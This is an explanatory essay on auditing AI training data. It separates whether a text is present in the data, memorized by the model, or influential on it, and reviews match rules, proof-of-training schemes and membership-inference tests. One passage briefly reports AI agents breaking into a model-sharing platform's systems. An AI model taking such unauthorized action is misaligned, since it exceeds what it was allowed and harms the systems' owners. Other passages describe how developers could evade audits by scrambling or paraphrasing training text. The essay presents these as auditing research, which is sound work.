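# Presence, memorization and influence: three claims that training-data audits must keep apart

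## Three claims an audit can make about training data

Training-data auditing is the practice of finding out what material went into an AI model and how that material affected it. Publishers do it to learn whether a developer copied their books, privacy regulators to trace personal records, and researchers to check whether test questions leaked into the training data. Auditors usually start by asking whether the developer trained the model on a particular text.

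Suppose the text is a laboratory manual on growing a dangerous virus. Safety auditors have good reason to ask about it. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke (2026) argue that a biology model's training data shape its capabilities, including hazardous ones. They sort pathogen data into five levels by how much each type is likely to add to capabilities of concern.

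The question about the manual can refer to three different claims, though. The claim of presence is that the manual is in the text the developer used for training. The claim of memorization is that someone could extract pages of the manual from the model. The claim of influence is that the model gives better help with virus work than it would have given without the manual. Showing that one is true does not show that the others are. An auditor who finds that the model cannot recite the manual has not shown that the developer left it out. A developer who deletes the manual and trains again may end up with a model that is just as helpful, because textbooks in the training data cover the same material.

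### How text becomes a model

A language model is a program that predicts text. It learns to do this from its training corpus, a collection of documents, much of it gathered from the web. Software first splits the documents into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training is the process of adjusting the model's weights, which determine these probabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that weights are the strengths of the connections in the model's neural network.

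Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the text that followed. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, one with a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6, and one with a probability of 1 has a loss of 0. A low average loss on a document means that the model predicts it well, whether because the developer trained on it or because it is full of stock phrases.

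Developers first pretrain a model on most of the corpus, then fine-tune it on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The manual could have entered the training data at either stage, so auditors should specify which stage they are examining.

After training, the model and its corpus are separate objects. The model is a very long list of numbers, and the corpus is a collection of data that the developer may keep, lose or decline to show. No index connects the two, so questions about the corpus need different evidence from questions about the model.

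### The definitions

Here *z* is the item, *D* is the dataset and *A* is the training procedure, so *A*(*D*) is the trained model. Training involves chance in the starting weights and the order of the examples, so *A*(*D*) is one draw from a range of possible models. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) stress in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that a second run on identical data will generally produce a different model.

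**Presence** holds when *z* is in *D* under a stated match rule. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) gives such a rule. Given a passage length, a measure of the difference between two texts and a tolerance, a passage is a member of *D* if *D* contains at least one passage of that length within the tolerance. A tolerance of zero requires an exact copy. Without a match rule, it is unclear whether an older edition of the manual, or a long quotation from it in a forum post, counts as presence. Presence does not depend on the model, so an auditor with the corpus could determine it before training began.

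**Memorization** holds when *A*(*D*) contains content specific to *z*. Content that a competent model would predict anyway, such as the end of a stock safety warning, is not specific. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, separates memorization, a fact about the model, from extraction, a fact about its outputs. Extraction means getting the model to produce the training text verbatim or nearly so. Extracting a long enough passage is strong evidence of memorization. Cooper puts the field's minimum length at 50 tokens, or about 37 words; shorter matches may be coincidence.

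A model's failure to reproduce a passage does not show that the passage was absent from its training data. A model that gives each of 50 successive tokens a probability of 0.9 predicts the passage very well, but the chance of producing all 50 in a row is 0.9 to the power of 50, about half a percent. An auditor who samples a few dozen times will probably see nothing. A reproduced passage also does not prove presence under every rule for what counts as a match. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) took sequences that a model could complete word for word, deleted the exact copies from the corpus and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them, because of near-duplicates, shorter overlapping fragments and patterns that any good model can continue.

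**Influence** is a difference between two averages. Choose a behavior *b* that one can express as a number, such as the share of test questions the model answers correctly. Then

influence of *z* on *b* = E[ *b*(*A*(*D*)) ] − E[ *b*(*A*(*D* without *z*)) ]

where E is the average over many training runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues call this the mean influence. They also show its blind spot: removing an example can greatly change how much the results vary from run to run while barely moving the average.

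The claim "the manual influenced the model" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a behavior and an alternative dataset. The behavior matters because the manual might improve answers about cell culture and leave the model's poetry unchanged. The alternative dataset matters because, if the corpus contains five near-copies of the manual, removing one can have a different effect from removing all five. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) trained 1,000 versions of a small language model on random halves of a set of question-and-answer records. Some records were unique, and others had four near-copies that differed by one token. Including a unique record lowered the model's loss on that record by 1.41 on average, compared with 0.50 for a record with near-copies. Yet the models reproduced the answers with near-copies far more closely,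 scoring 0.36 on a standard measure of textual overlap, compared with 0.07 for unique records. An auditor who deleted single records would therefore have ranked the records with near-copies as less memorized, even though their text was easier to extract.

That experiment measures an item's influence on the model's loss on the same item. With the sign flipped, since a lower loss means better prediction, this is one of the common measures of memorization. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, use accuracy instead of loss and state that the memorization of *x* equals the influence of *x* on *x*. Memorization in this sense is a special case of influence. Safety auditors usually worry about a different case, where the manual changes the model's answers to questions that don't appear in the manual.

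These definitions specify what an auditor is claiming but not how to test it. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) argues that attribution research should also keep the claim separate from the method, because practical shortcuts can measure something other than the effect of retraining without the item.

### A worked example with invented figures

Every figure in this example is invented. A laboratory trains 40 small models with the same recipe and the same corpus, except that only 20 of the runs include the virus manual. It then measures three things in each model. The reproduction rate is the share of the manual's passages that the model, given the opening, continues word for word for 50 tokens. The loss is the average per token over the whole manual. The troubleshooting score is the share of practical questions about growing viruses that the model answers correctly. None of these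 questions quotes the manual.

| Invented case | Reproduction rate, with / without the manual | Loss on the manual, with / without | Troubleshooting score, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence alone | 0% / 0% | 2.40 / 2.40 | 41% / 41% |
| Presence with memorization | 38% / 0% | 1.10 / 2.40 | 41% / 41% |
| Influence without reproduction | 0% / 0% | 2.31 / 2.40 | 53% / 41% |

The manual is present in all three cases, because the laboratory put it there. In the case of presence alone, only a search of the corpus would reveal it, since none of these measurements would. In the memorization case, the models recite more than a third of the passages but are no better at troubleshooting. The manual's publisher has grounds to complain about the copying, but this test gives a safety auditor no cause for concern. In the last case, the models reproduce nothing word for word, so an extraction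 test would find nothing, but the manual has added 12 points to the score that matters for safety. The loss has also dropped slightly, by 0.09. Whether that drop counts as memorization depends on the threshold the auditor set beforehand, so "influence without reproduction" is a safer description than "influence without memorization".

The example uses 40 models because scores vary between training runs. Suppose troubleshooting scores within each group have a standard deviation of 4 points. With 20 models on each side, the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points, and a gap of 12 is far larger than that. With one model on each side, the standard error is about 5.7 points, so a true effect of 4 points would be hard to distinguish from noise. With 40 models, the same effect would be about three standard errors. *TRAP* (2026) describes a single pair of models, one trained with the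 sample and one without, as an unbiased but noisy estimate. Zhang and colleagues judged single pairs too noisy to use and trained 400 models per dataset, each on a random quarter of the documents.

Randomizing which texts go into the training data takes less compute than training many models. For *Hubble* (2025), Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained pairs of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters. The models in each pair differed only in a set of book passages, biographies and test questions inserted into the training data of one of them. The researchers chose at random which texts to insert and how often, from zero to 256 times, so the texts left out serve as a comparison for the ones put in. They found that if a password occurs only once in the training data, a model memorizes it better when the rest of the corpus is small than when it is large, which shows that presence alone doesn't determine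 how well a model memorizes a text.

### What the auditor has to work with

An auditor who examines a commercial model is in a worse position than the laboratory, with only one model and no label to show which group it belongs to. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) notes that only one of the two outcomes being compared can be observed, while the other is counterfactual. How far the auditor can make up for this depends on access.

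Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out the usual terms for an auditor's access. Black-box access lets the auditor query the model and see its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities, and white-box access includes the weights. Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, including code, documentation and training data. A slightly different division is more useful for the three claims.

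| What the auditor has | Presence | Memorization | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text outputs | Inferred, if a long passage comes out | Shown, if a long passage comes out | Not testable: the behavior is visible, its cause is not |
| Token probabilities | Inferred, by comparison with texts known to be absent | Testable even for passages that never come out | Not testable |
| Weights | Inferred, as with probabilities | As with probabilities, and fine-tuning may bring out more | Estimates only, for texts the auditor already holds |
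| The corpus | Settled by search under a match rule | Not testable alone, but supplies the passages to try | Not testable alone, but supplies the candidate causes |
| Corpus and the means to retrain | Settled by search | Measured against models without the item | Measured directly |

Token probabilities can reveal memorization that an auditor limited to text outputs would miss. Cooper and colleagues compared passages from books with matched text that could not have been in training, using Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose weights anyone can download. For some books, a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ was too high to be explained by ordinary predictability. Sampling would almost never produce a passage that unlikely.

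Access to a model's weights is less useful for establishing presence than its reputation suggests, because an auditor who has every weight may still have to guess whether a particular file was in the training data. White-box access typically doesn't include that data, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, and Casper and colleagues list evaluations of data among the things that only outside-the-box access permits.

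*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) found that evaluators "rarely — if ever" receive training data. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators but doesn't define it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access to make the term specific, and treats information about training data separately from access to the model. Access was limited even after a serious incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), the only outside investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days on seven agreed questions, and they could not query the main model involved.

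Goyal and colleagues also show that an auditor can sometimes make up for poor access with more queries or more computing power. Their experiments dealt with fairness, manipulated responses and lying, and it is doubtful that this substitution also works for presence. More queries can strengthen an inference that the manual was in the corpus, but under a strict match rule an auditor can settle the question only by checking the corpus itself.

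Measuring influence is difficult for a different reason, the cost of repeated training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and nobody will do that 40 times to learn about one manual. Fine-tuning runs are short enough to be affordable, and where a company has fine-tuned a publicly available model, an auditor can still query the original for comparison. For pretraining data, direct measurements of influence come from models far smaller than the ones people worry about, so an auditor who applies them to a leading system is extrapolating.

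## What counts as being in the training data

An auditor with access to the whole corpus still has to decide what counts as a match for a document. Developers clean and split documents before training on them, and the web is full of excerpts, translations and summaries of other people's texts. Two reasonable match rules can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether the same corpus contains a given document.

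### Matching by shared runs of words

Most rules in use are based on matching n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, characters or tokens. An invented sentence from the virus manual serves as an example: "Label every flask before moving it to the incubator on the second floor." It has 13 words and so contains six 8-grams. The first is "Label every flask before moving it to the" and the last is "it to the incubator on the second floor". Under the simplest rule, which Liu and colleagues adopt, the sentence counts as being in the corpus if any training document contains at least one of the six.

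Developers have chosen different values of n. According to *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), OpenAI counted a shared 13-gram as contamination of a test question in its GPT-3 paper and 50 shared characters in its GPT-4 report. Meta used a threshold of 8 shared tokens for Llama 3. The table applies three rules to the sentence about the flasks.

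| Text in the corpus | Longest shared run | 6-word rule | 8-word rule | 50-character rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A forum post that quotes the sentence exactly | 13 words | Match | Match | Match |
| "Label each flask before moving it into the incubator on the second floor." | 6 words | Match | No match | No match |
| "A technician repaired the incubator on the second floor." | 6 words | Match | No match | No match |
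| "Flasks need labels before they go in the upstairs incubator." | 1 word | No match | No match | No match |
| A German translation | None | No match | No match | No match |

Changing two words gets the sentence past the 8-word and 50-character rules. A 6-word rule catches the edited sentence, but it also catches a repair notice unrelated to the manual. No n-word rule catches the paraphrase or the translation, because both remove the shared wording and keep the meaning, as *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) notes.

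Under a rule that counts any overlap as presence, one forum post that quotes one sentence is enough for the manual to count as present, though the model may have seen none of its other pages. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) instead takes 50-character strings from the item, moving forward one word at a time, and computes the share that appears somewhere in the corpus. It labels the item "clean" if the share is below 20%, "dirty" if it is 80% or more, and "suspicious" if it is in between. A long manual with one quoted sentence would be clean. But the strings can come from different documents, so a hundred posts that each quote a different page could make the manual dirty even if nobody ever put the whole manual online.

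There is no agreed value of n. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) found that a reasonable n depends on the length of the tested texts. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) compared values from 8 to 20 and found that anything above 8 missed test questions whose presence seemed to raise scores. *WinoWhat* (2025) combined a search with a language model's judgment. It found the longest run of words that each test sentence shared with the corpus, extracted the 100 words around each occurrence, and asked OpenAI's o1 model whether the full sentence was there. This method can handle stray characters and small edits, but it would miss a translation because it starts from a shared run of words.

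Text generated by another model is even harder to classify. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (2026) describes a dishonest trainer who paraphrases stolen records, or passes them through another model and trains on its output. The new model gains the knowledge in the records without training on the original wording that would reveal the theft.

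### Deleting the matches and training again

Liu and colleagues found that their retrained model still completed about 40% of the sequences deleted from its corpus. They also measured what stricter match rules would achieve. They trained models with 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They then gave the models the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether the most likely continuation matched the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters completed 151,598 sequences this way.

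Deleting only the exact copies removed 0.05% of the corpus. The strictest filter removed any 50-token stretch that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a completed sequence, which deleted 31% of the corpus. The model retrained on what was left still completed about 1% of the sequences.

To find out why sequences survived, the researchers searched the original corpus for text similar to a few randomly chosen ones and found near-duplicates of each. A passage from the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution survived exact deletion because other pages quoted it with an ellipsis or with "state" in lower case. An essay-writing service had posted the same sales pitch on several pages, changing only the essay's title. As the filter tightened, the survivors were increasingly patterns that a competent model can continue without having seen them, such as the ten times table or a row of links from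 A to Z. GPT-2 XL, an older model with different training data, also completed a growing share of them. The researchers found no case of a model composing a distinctive passage by itself.

The 40% figure describes the openings of web pages, where websites put their templates. The paper's examples include many study-guide citations, surname pages and titles of slide shows. A paragraph from the middle of a laboratory manual probably has fewer near-copies, so exact deletion might work better on it, although the experiment did not measure this.

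In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues set out to defeat the rule on purpose. They chose three texts of about 250 tokens, all too recent for the models to have seen, or almost certainly so. One was an excerpt from a *New York Times* article and another a post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. They made up to 2,000 scrambled versions of each text and fine-tuned models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on them. How well this worked depended on the scrambling:

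- **Excerpts padded with random tokens** mostly failed when the excerpts were 25 tokens long. Some models succeeded with 100.
- **Random replacement of tokens** worked very well. Even the smallest model completed Karpathy's post word for word after training on versions in which about half the tokens were random.
- **Random capital letters** generally worked too. To a reader "tHIs" is the same word as "this", but the software splits it into different tokens, so the n-grams no longer match.

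Larger models did better at this, and a few steps of fine-tuning could be enough. A developer could therefore train a model to recite a text and truthfully report that the training data shares no n-gram of the stated length with the text.

### Whether the choice of n is at fault

Liu and colleagues conclude that the underlying problem is the "auxiliary information" that reaches the training procedure and that a membership rule leaves out, rather than the way overlap is measured. Making the scrambled versions required the original text, so information about that text entered training even though, under the rule, the text itself did not.

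The paper's own results only partly support this. In the retraining experiment, nobody had planted any text, and replacing exact matches with five-token matches cut the survivors from 40% to 1%. The choice of n explains nearly all of that result, though the short n removed far too much data. Better measures would also catch most of the scrambling. Llama 3's 8-token rule would catch a 25-token excerpt. Converting everything to lower case before the search undoes the random capitals, and a search that tolerates substitutions should find a document that keeps half of an article's tokens in their original places. The paper also ends with a call for new similarity measures, which is inconsistent with the view that similarity is not the problem.

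The argument is much stronger for paraphrases, translations and model-written text. An auditor could search by meaning instead of wording, but that would flag every textbook that covers the same laboratory methods. A paraphrase of the manual differs from an independent textbook in that somebody made the paraphrase from the manual. This suggests adding a rule of derivation, under which an item counts as present if anyone used it to produce training text. To apply that rule, the auditor needs records of how the developer made the data, because the data alone won't show whether the item was used. A useful finding of absence would then be something like "no 8-token overlap after conversion to lower case, and no record of the manual among the sources for translated or generated text".

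### What a search and a training log can establish

An auditor can apply a rule based on wording quickly, even to a very large corpus. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that searches the 4.6 trillion tokens behind OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public. Its index lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows, so finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. For a model response of about 450 tokens, the search takes about 4.5 seconds. The index covers pretraining, a shorter middle stage and the final fine-tuning, so the auditor can also see which stage a text came from. For example, when the model solved a mathematics competition problem, one line of its calculation appeared word for word in the fine-tuning data. The researchers warn against treating such a match as the cause of the output, which would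 be a claim about influence.

A search covers files, though, and the files may differ from what the model processed. Developers draw more heavily on some sources than on others, so a model may process one document several times and skip another. The OLMoTrace index leaves out middle-stage sources that already appeared in pretraining. That makes sense for finding text, but an auditor who used the index to count repetitions would undercount them. Deletions are a more serious problem. If a developer trains on the manual for a month and then removes it from the corpus, a search of the current files will find nothing, even though the manual was in the model's training data.

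A training log can fill these gaps if it records which text went into which step. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) provides such a record for a model with 1.6 billion parameters. A starting number, the random seed, fixes the order of all the documents, and the saved state includes the number of documents used from each source and the number of passes completed. An auditor can use a log like this to work out when the model was trained on a document and how often.

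### Checking the records against the training run

The developer writes the log, so a developer with something to hide could falsify it. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) named the problem of ruling this out "proof of training data" in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. In their protocol, the developer hands over the code, the data in training order and a series of checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). The verifier trains from one checkpoint on the listed data and checks whether the resulting weights are close to the next checkpoint.

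Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so Choi and colleagues added a less demanding test. A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, and the effect then fades. If the log is true, each checkpoint should show a jump on the text listed just before it. Running their new tests on 1% of the data takes about 1.3% of the original training compute. The tests can expose data that the developer listed but never used, but not data that it used without listing, since the verifier has no text to test. Retraining the right stretch of the run would reveal the unlisted data, but a verifier who can retrain only a few stretches will probably miss an addition as small as one virus manual. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations for this reason.

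The odds are easy to work out. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, study companies that fine-tune models for clients. The company seals its records with hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the file, and only then learns which steps the auditor will replay. If a run has *N* steps, *k* of them would fail a check and the auditor picks *s* at random, the chance of catching at least one is

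P = 1 − C(*N* − *k*, *s*) / C(*N*, *s*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With 200 steps and 10 checks, the chance is 41% if ten steps are bad and 5% if only one is. To have a 95% chance of catching a single bad step, the auditor would have to pick 190 of the 200. Xia and colleagues also tried concentrating the checks on steps with unusual loss or unusually large changes to the weights. This cut the time for an audit by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates, but it added 38% in a test with skipped updates, which did not look unusual.

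An intact chain of hashes shows that nobody altered the record after it was sealed, but not whether the claimed training produced it (*Auditability Is Not One Property*, 2026). The replay is needed to check that.

Newer systems make the replay more exact or less work. Ordinarily, two computers that run the same training step get slightly different weights, because they add numbers in different orders and round as they go. A verifier therefore has to accept a near match, and could miss a small addition to the training data. Donaghy and colleagues forced every machine to use the same order, so anyone can replay a step of OPEN-1B on a home computer and compare the result bit for bit. The training took about five times as long as an ordinary run. Replay also detects added data only if someone replays the step that used it, and the developers hope that many volunteers will together cover the whole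 run.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) trades some certainty for speed. Its software signs a fingerprint of the weights and the data at every update and replays about 1% of updates, chosen at random. On a model with 2 billion parameters, it slowed training by at most 19%. Outsiders can then ask whether a given text was in the data or was left out. In tests with smaller models, the system almost always detected hidden data when it was spread evenly over the run in the amounts that known poisoning attacks require. But a text used in only one update would have about a 1% chance of being replayed. The scheme also assumes that the developer cannot forge or tamper with the signing program, which runs on the developer's own machines. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes collecting the evidence from taps on the data center's network instead, so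 that less depends on software the developer controls.

All of this is difficult if the developer refuses to show the data. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data, might help. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to a dataset, proves that training on it produced the weights, and later answers questions computed over the hidden data. An auditor could submit a match rule as the question. However, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, call proofs of full training "prohibitively expensive at Transformer scale", meaning for the type of network behind today's language models. They instead prove how well the finished model predicts text that the auditor selects, which does not definitely establish what was in the corpus. The developer must also commit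 to the dataset before seeing the auditor's test data, because otherwise it can prepare training data that will pass. Most of the schemes that *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examined either trust the developer's data or model, or do not specify when the developer sees the test data.

None of this is in routine use for the largest models. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang wrote in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026) that enforcement of rules based on training compute still relies on what developers report about themselves.

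Even a flawless replay would not show whether the training text was derived from another text. Suppose the developer asks a second model to rewrite the manual, trains on the rewritten version and logs every step honestly. Each step will replay correctly, but a search for the manual's wording will find nothing. To learn where the rewritten text came from, the auditor would need the instructions given to the second model. If that model wrote from memory, the auditor would need its training records too.

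## Inferring presence from a trained model

Few outside auditors see the corpus or a training log, so most must work from the finished model. Membership inference means deciding from a trained model's outputs whether an item was in its training data. Researchers call items in the data members and all others non-members. They call the tests attacks because the subject began as a privacy problem. Someone who finds a person's record in the training data of a hospital's model, for example, has learned that the person was a patient there. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, trained a second model to distinguish a classifier's predictions on its training data from its predictions on new data. The attack worked on classifiers built with commercial services from Google and Amazon, but large language models have proved much harder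 to test.

### From a loss threshold to a likelihood ratio

In the simplest test, the auditor computes the model's average loss on an item and reports the item as present if the loss is below a threshold. But a safety notice made of stock phrases might have a loss of 1.2 in a model that wasn't trained on it, while a page of the virus manual might have a loss of 2.3 in a model that was. Any threshold high enough to report the page as present would also wrongly report the notice as present.

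Some methods correct for how predictable a text is with little extra computation. An auditor can divide the loss by the size of the compressed text, subtract the loss of a second, smaller model, or average the loss over only the least predictable tokens (Min-K%). Hallinan, Jung and colleagues compared these with a method that needs only text outputs in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025). They gave a model the first half of a text, sampled 50 or 100 continuations, and measured how much of the real second half the continuations reproduced as matching runs of words.

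The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, takes far more work. It replaces rough corrections for difficulty with measurements on reference models, which the auditor trains for the purpose:

1. Collect a pool of texts that includes the item. Train many reference models with the target model's recipe, each on a random half of the pool, so that about half of them see the item.
2. Compute each reference model's loss on the item.
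3. Fit one normal curve to the losses of the models trained with the item and another to the losses of the models trained without it.
4. Compute the target model's loss on the item, and divide the height of the "with" curve at that point by the height of the "without" curve.

In symbols, if ℓ is the target model's loss on item *x*,

LiRA score of *x* = p_with(ℓ) / p_without(ℓ)

In an invented example, reference models trained with the manual have an average loss of 2.30 on it, and those trained without it average 2.40, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each group. The target model's loss is 2.32, which is 0.4 standard deviations from the first average and 1.6 from the second. The score is exp((1.6² − 0.4²)/2), or about 3.3, so this loss is 3.3 times as likely if the manual was present. For the safety notice, both groups would average about 1.2 and the score would be close to 1, so a low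 loss would not be evidence that the notice was present.

An auditor can make any of these tests stricter or more lenient by moving the threshold. The true positive rate is the share of members that the test classifies as present, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it classifies as present. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold gives a curve. The area under this curve, the AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

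Anyone accusing a developer needs a test with a low false positive rate, and AUC is a poor guide to how a test performs at low rates. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* compares two ways of combining evidence from the passages of a scientific paper. Their AUCs were almost the same (0.760 and 0.755), but at a false positive rate of 1%, the first detected 7.4% of the members and the second 15.6%.

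### What 4,000 reference models achieved

Training each reference model takes about as much compute as training the target, so for years nobody knew whether weak results on language models came from low-compute tests or from the models themselves. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) investigated this by training over 4,000 GPT-2-style reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on parts of C4, a public collection of web text. Their largest pool held 100 million texts, while earlier studies had used fewer than 100,000. Going from 128 to 256 reference models improved the AUC by only 0.2%, so they used 128 per attack.

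In the main experiment, each model trained for one epoch, a single pass over its data, with 20 tokens per parameter. A single pass is common in large training runs, and the ratio comes from a well-known rule for using compute efficiently.

| Parameters in the target model | AUC of LiRA after one epoch |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
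| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

The attack beat guessing at every model size but never reached 0.7. The researchers had expected roughly equal results across sizes, and they offer only tentative explanations for the irregular pattern. When they gave every model the same 8.3 million texts, larger models were consistently easier to attack. An auditor therefore can't assume that a rate measured on a small model holds for a larger one trained on more data.

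Repetition made the attack stronger. Against a model with 44 million parameters, its AUC was 0.620 after one pass over the training data and 0.744 after two passes over half as much data. Against a model with 140 million parameters, its AUC rose from 0.573 after the first epoch to 0.797 after the tenth. But at very low false positive rates, the attack sometimes found fewer members after later epochs than after earlier ones.

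For many individual training texts, the chance of a correct verdict was close to one half, and a different random seed could reverse the verdict. Longer texts and texts used late in training were easier to detect.

Hayes and colleagues describe their results as an upper limit on what weaker attacks could achieve in this setting, where the texts for the 140-million-parameter model averaged only about 400 tokens. The AUC of 0.755 for scientific papers came from a 6.9-billion-parameter model and eight passages of 1,024 tokens per paper, which give a test much more evidence. Still, *OLMo-Detect* (2026) is consistent with the LiRA results. This benchmark covers every training stage of OLMo 2, matches members with non-members on three characteristics and checks the non-members against the corpus. The best attack reached an AUC of 0.68, and curated mathematics data was much easier to detect than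 any other type.

### High scores and base rates

For the 140-million-parameter model, Hayes and colleagues then took the 1,000 texts that LiRA scored as most likely to be members. Of these, 713 were members. The researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and computed the probability that it would produce the next 50. They could not extract any of the 713 with meaningful probability. The easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

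For these texts, LiRA detected a real trace of training, but that trace had no practical consequence for extraction. A text's vulnerability to LiRA did not correlate with its vulnerability to extraction. The model was small and was trained on each text only once, so a larger model or repeated text might well give a different result. But a publisher who uses a test like this to show that a work was in the training data has not shown that the model can reproduce it.

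The 713 members also came with 287 false alarms, even though these were the highest scores in a pool of about 14 million texts. Members made up half of the pool, so the odds before the test were even, and the ratio of 713 to 287 measures the strength of the evidence. It is about 2.5. To use it for another item, the auditor multiplies the prior odds:

odds after the test = odds before the test × 2.5

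Suppose that, before testing, the auditor gives the virus manual a 1% chance of being in the corpus, or odds of 1 to 99. A score as high as those in the top 1,000 raises the odds to about 2.5 to 99, a probability of about 2.4%. The same score would raise a starting probability of 50% to 71%, and one of 90% to 96%. The final estimate therefore depends mostly on what the auditor already knew. Learning that the developer had copied the website that hosts the manual would probably change the estimate much more than the test does. An ordinary score would be weaker evidence still, because this calculation uses the group with the highest scores.

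### Dates mistaken for membership

Several earlier papers had reported AUCs of about 0.8 on much larger models without training any reference models. They used dates to label texts as members or non-members of the training data. In WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, the members are Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and the non-members are articles from after 2023. The two groups also differ in subject and style, so a test can separate them without detecting whether the model was trained on them.

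Two papers from 2024 made the problem widely known. Duan and colleagues, in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found that attacks often barely beat guessing when members and non-members came from the same source. Das, Zhang and Tramèr, in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, sorted benchmark texts into members and non-members without consulting the model. Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, give an extreme example, a model whose output is always the same. If the members are books published before 2020 and the non-members are books published after 2023, an auditor can tell them apart by their vocabulary and may wrongly conclude that the model leaks its training data, even though it contains no information about any book.

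Hallinan and colleagues measured the effect of better matching. On Wikipedia articles split by date, their text-only method had an AUC of 0.84 for GPT-4. They then built a harder set in which the members were old versions of articles and the non-members were recent versions of the same articles, and the AUC fell to 0.57. For LLaMA 65B, an open-weight model, the AUC of Min-K% fell from 0.76 to 0.58, though that of the text-only method stayed at 0.64.

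Dates may not explain the whole fall. Two versions of an article share many sentences, so a model that learned the old version will also predict much of the new one. Rezaei and Liu had already found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) that attacks often flag items that closely resemble a member. They concluded that a test can identify a memorized group of similar items but can't reliably determine which of them the developer used. A positive result for the manual might therefore come from an older edition, which counts as presence under only some match rules.

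### The unknown false positive rate

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, make a more general objection, which would apply to future attacks too. To convince a judge, an accuser has to show that the test would rarely point to this item if the developer had not used it. For a fixed item *x*, that rate is

false positive rate = Pr[ the test reports *x* as present | the developer trained without *x* ]

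with the probability taken over repeated training runs. Measuring it means retraining the target model many times without *x*. An outsider doesn't know the rest of the data or the exact recipe and could not afford the runs anyway.

Auditors usually measure the share of other texts absent from the training data that the test flags, which can differ greatly from the chance that it wrongly flags the text in question, *x*. Zhang and colleagues show this with a small example. Suppose that a model trained without *x* has a loss of 0 on *x* in half of all training runs and 1 in the other half, while its loss on every other absent text is always 1. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 will wrongly flag *x* half the time, but an auditor who checks the test on the other texts will find no false positives.

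How damaging this is depends on the audit. A regulator who screens thousands of documents might reasonably care about the average share of wrong results, and can estimate it using well-matched texts. A developer accused of using one book can fairly reply that the average is weak evidence about that book.

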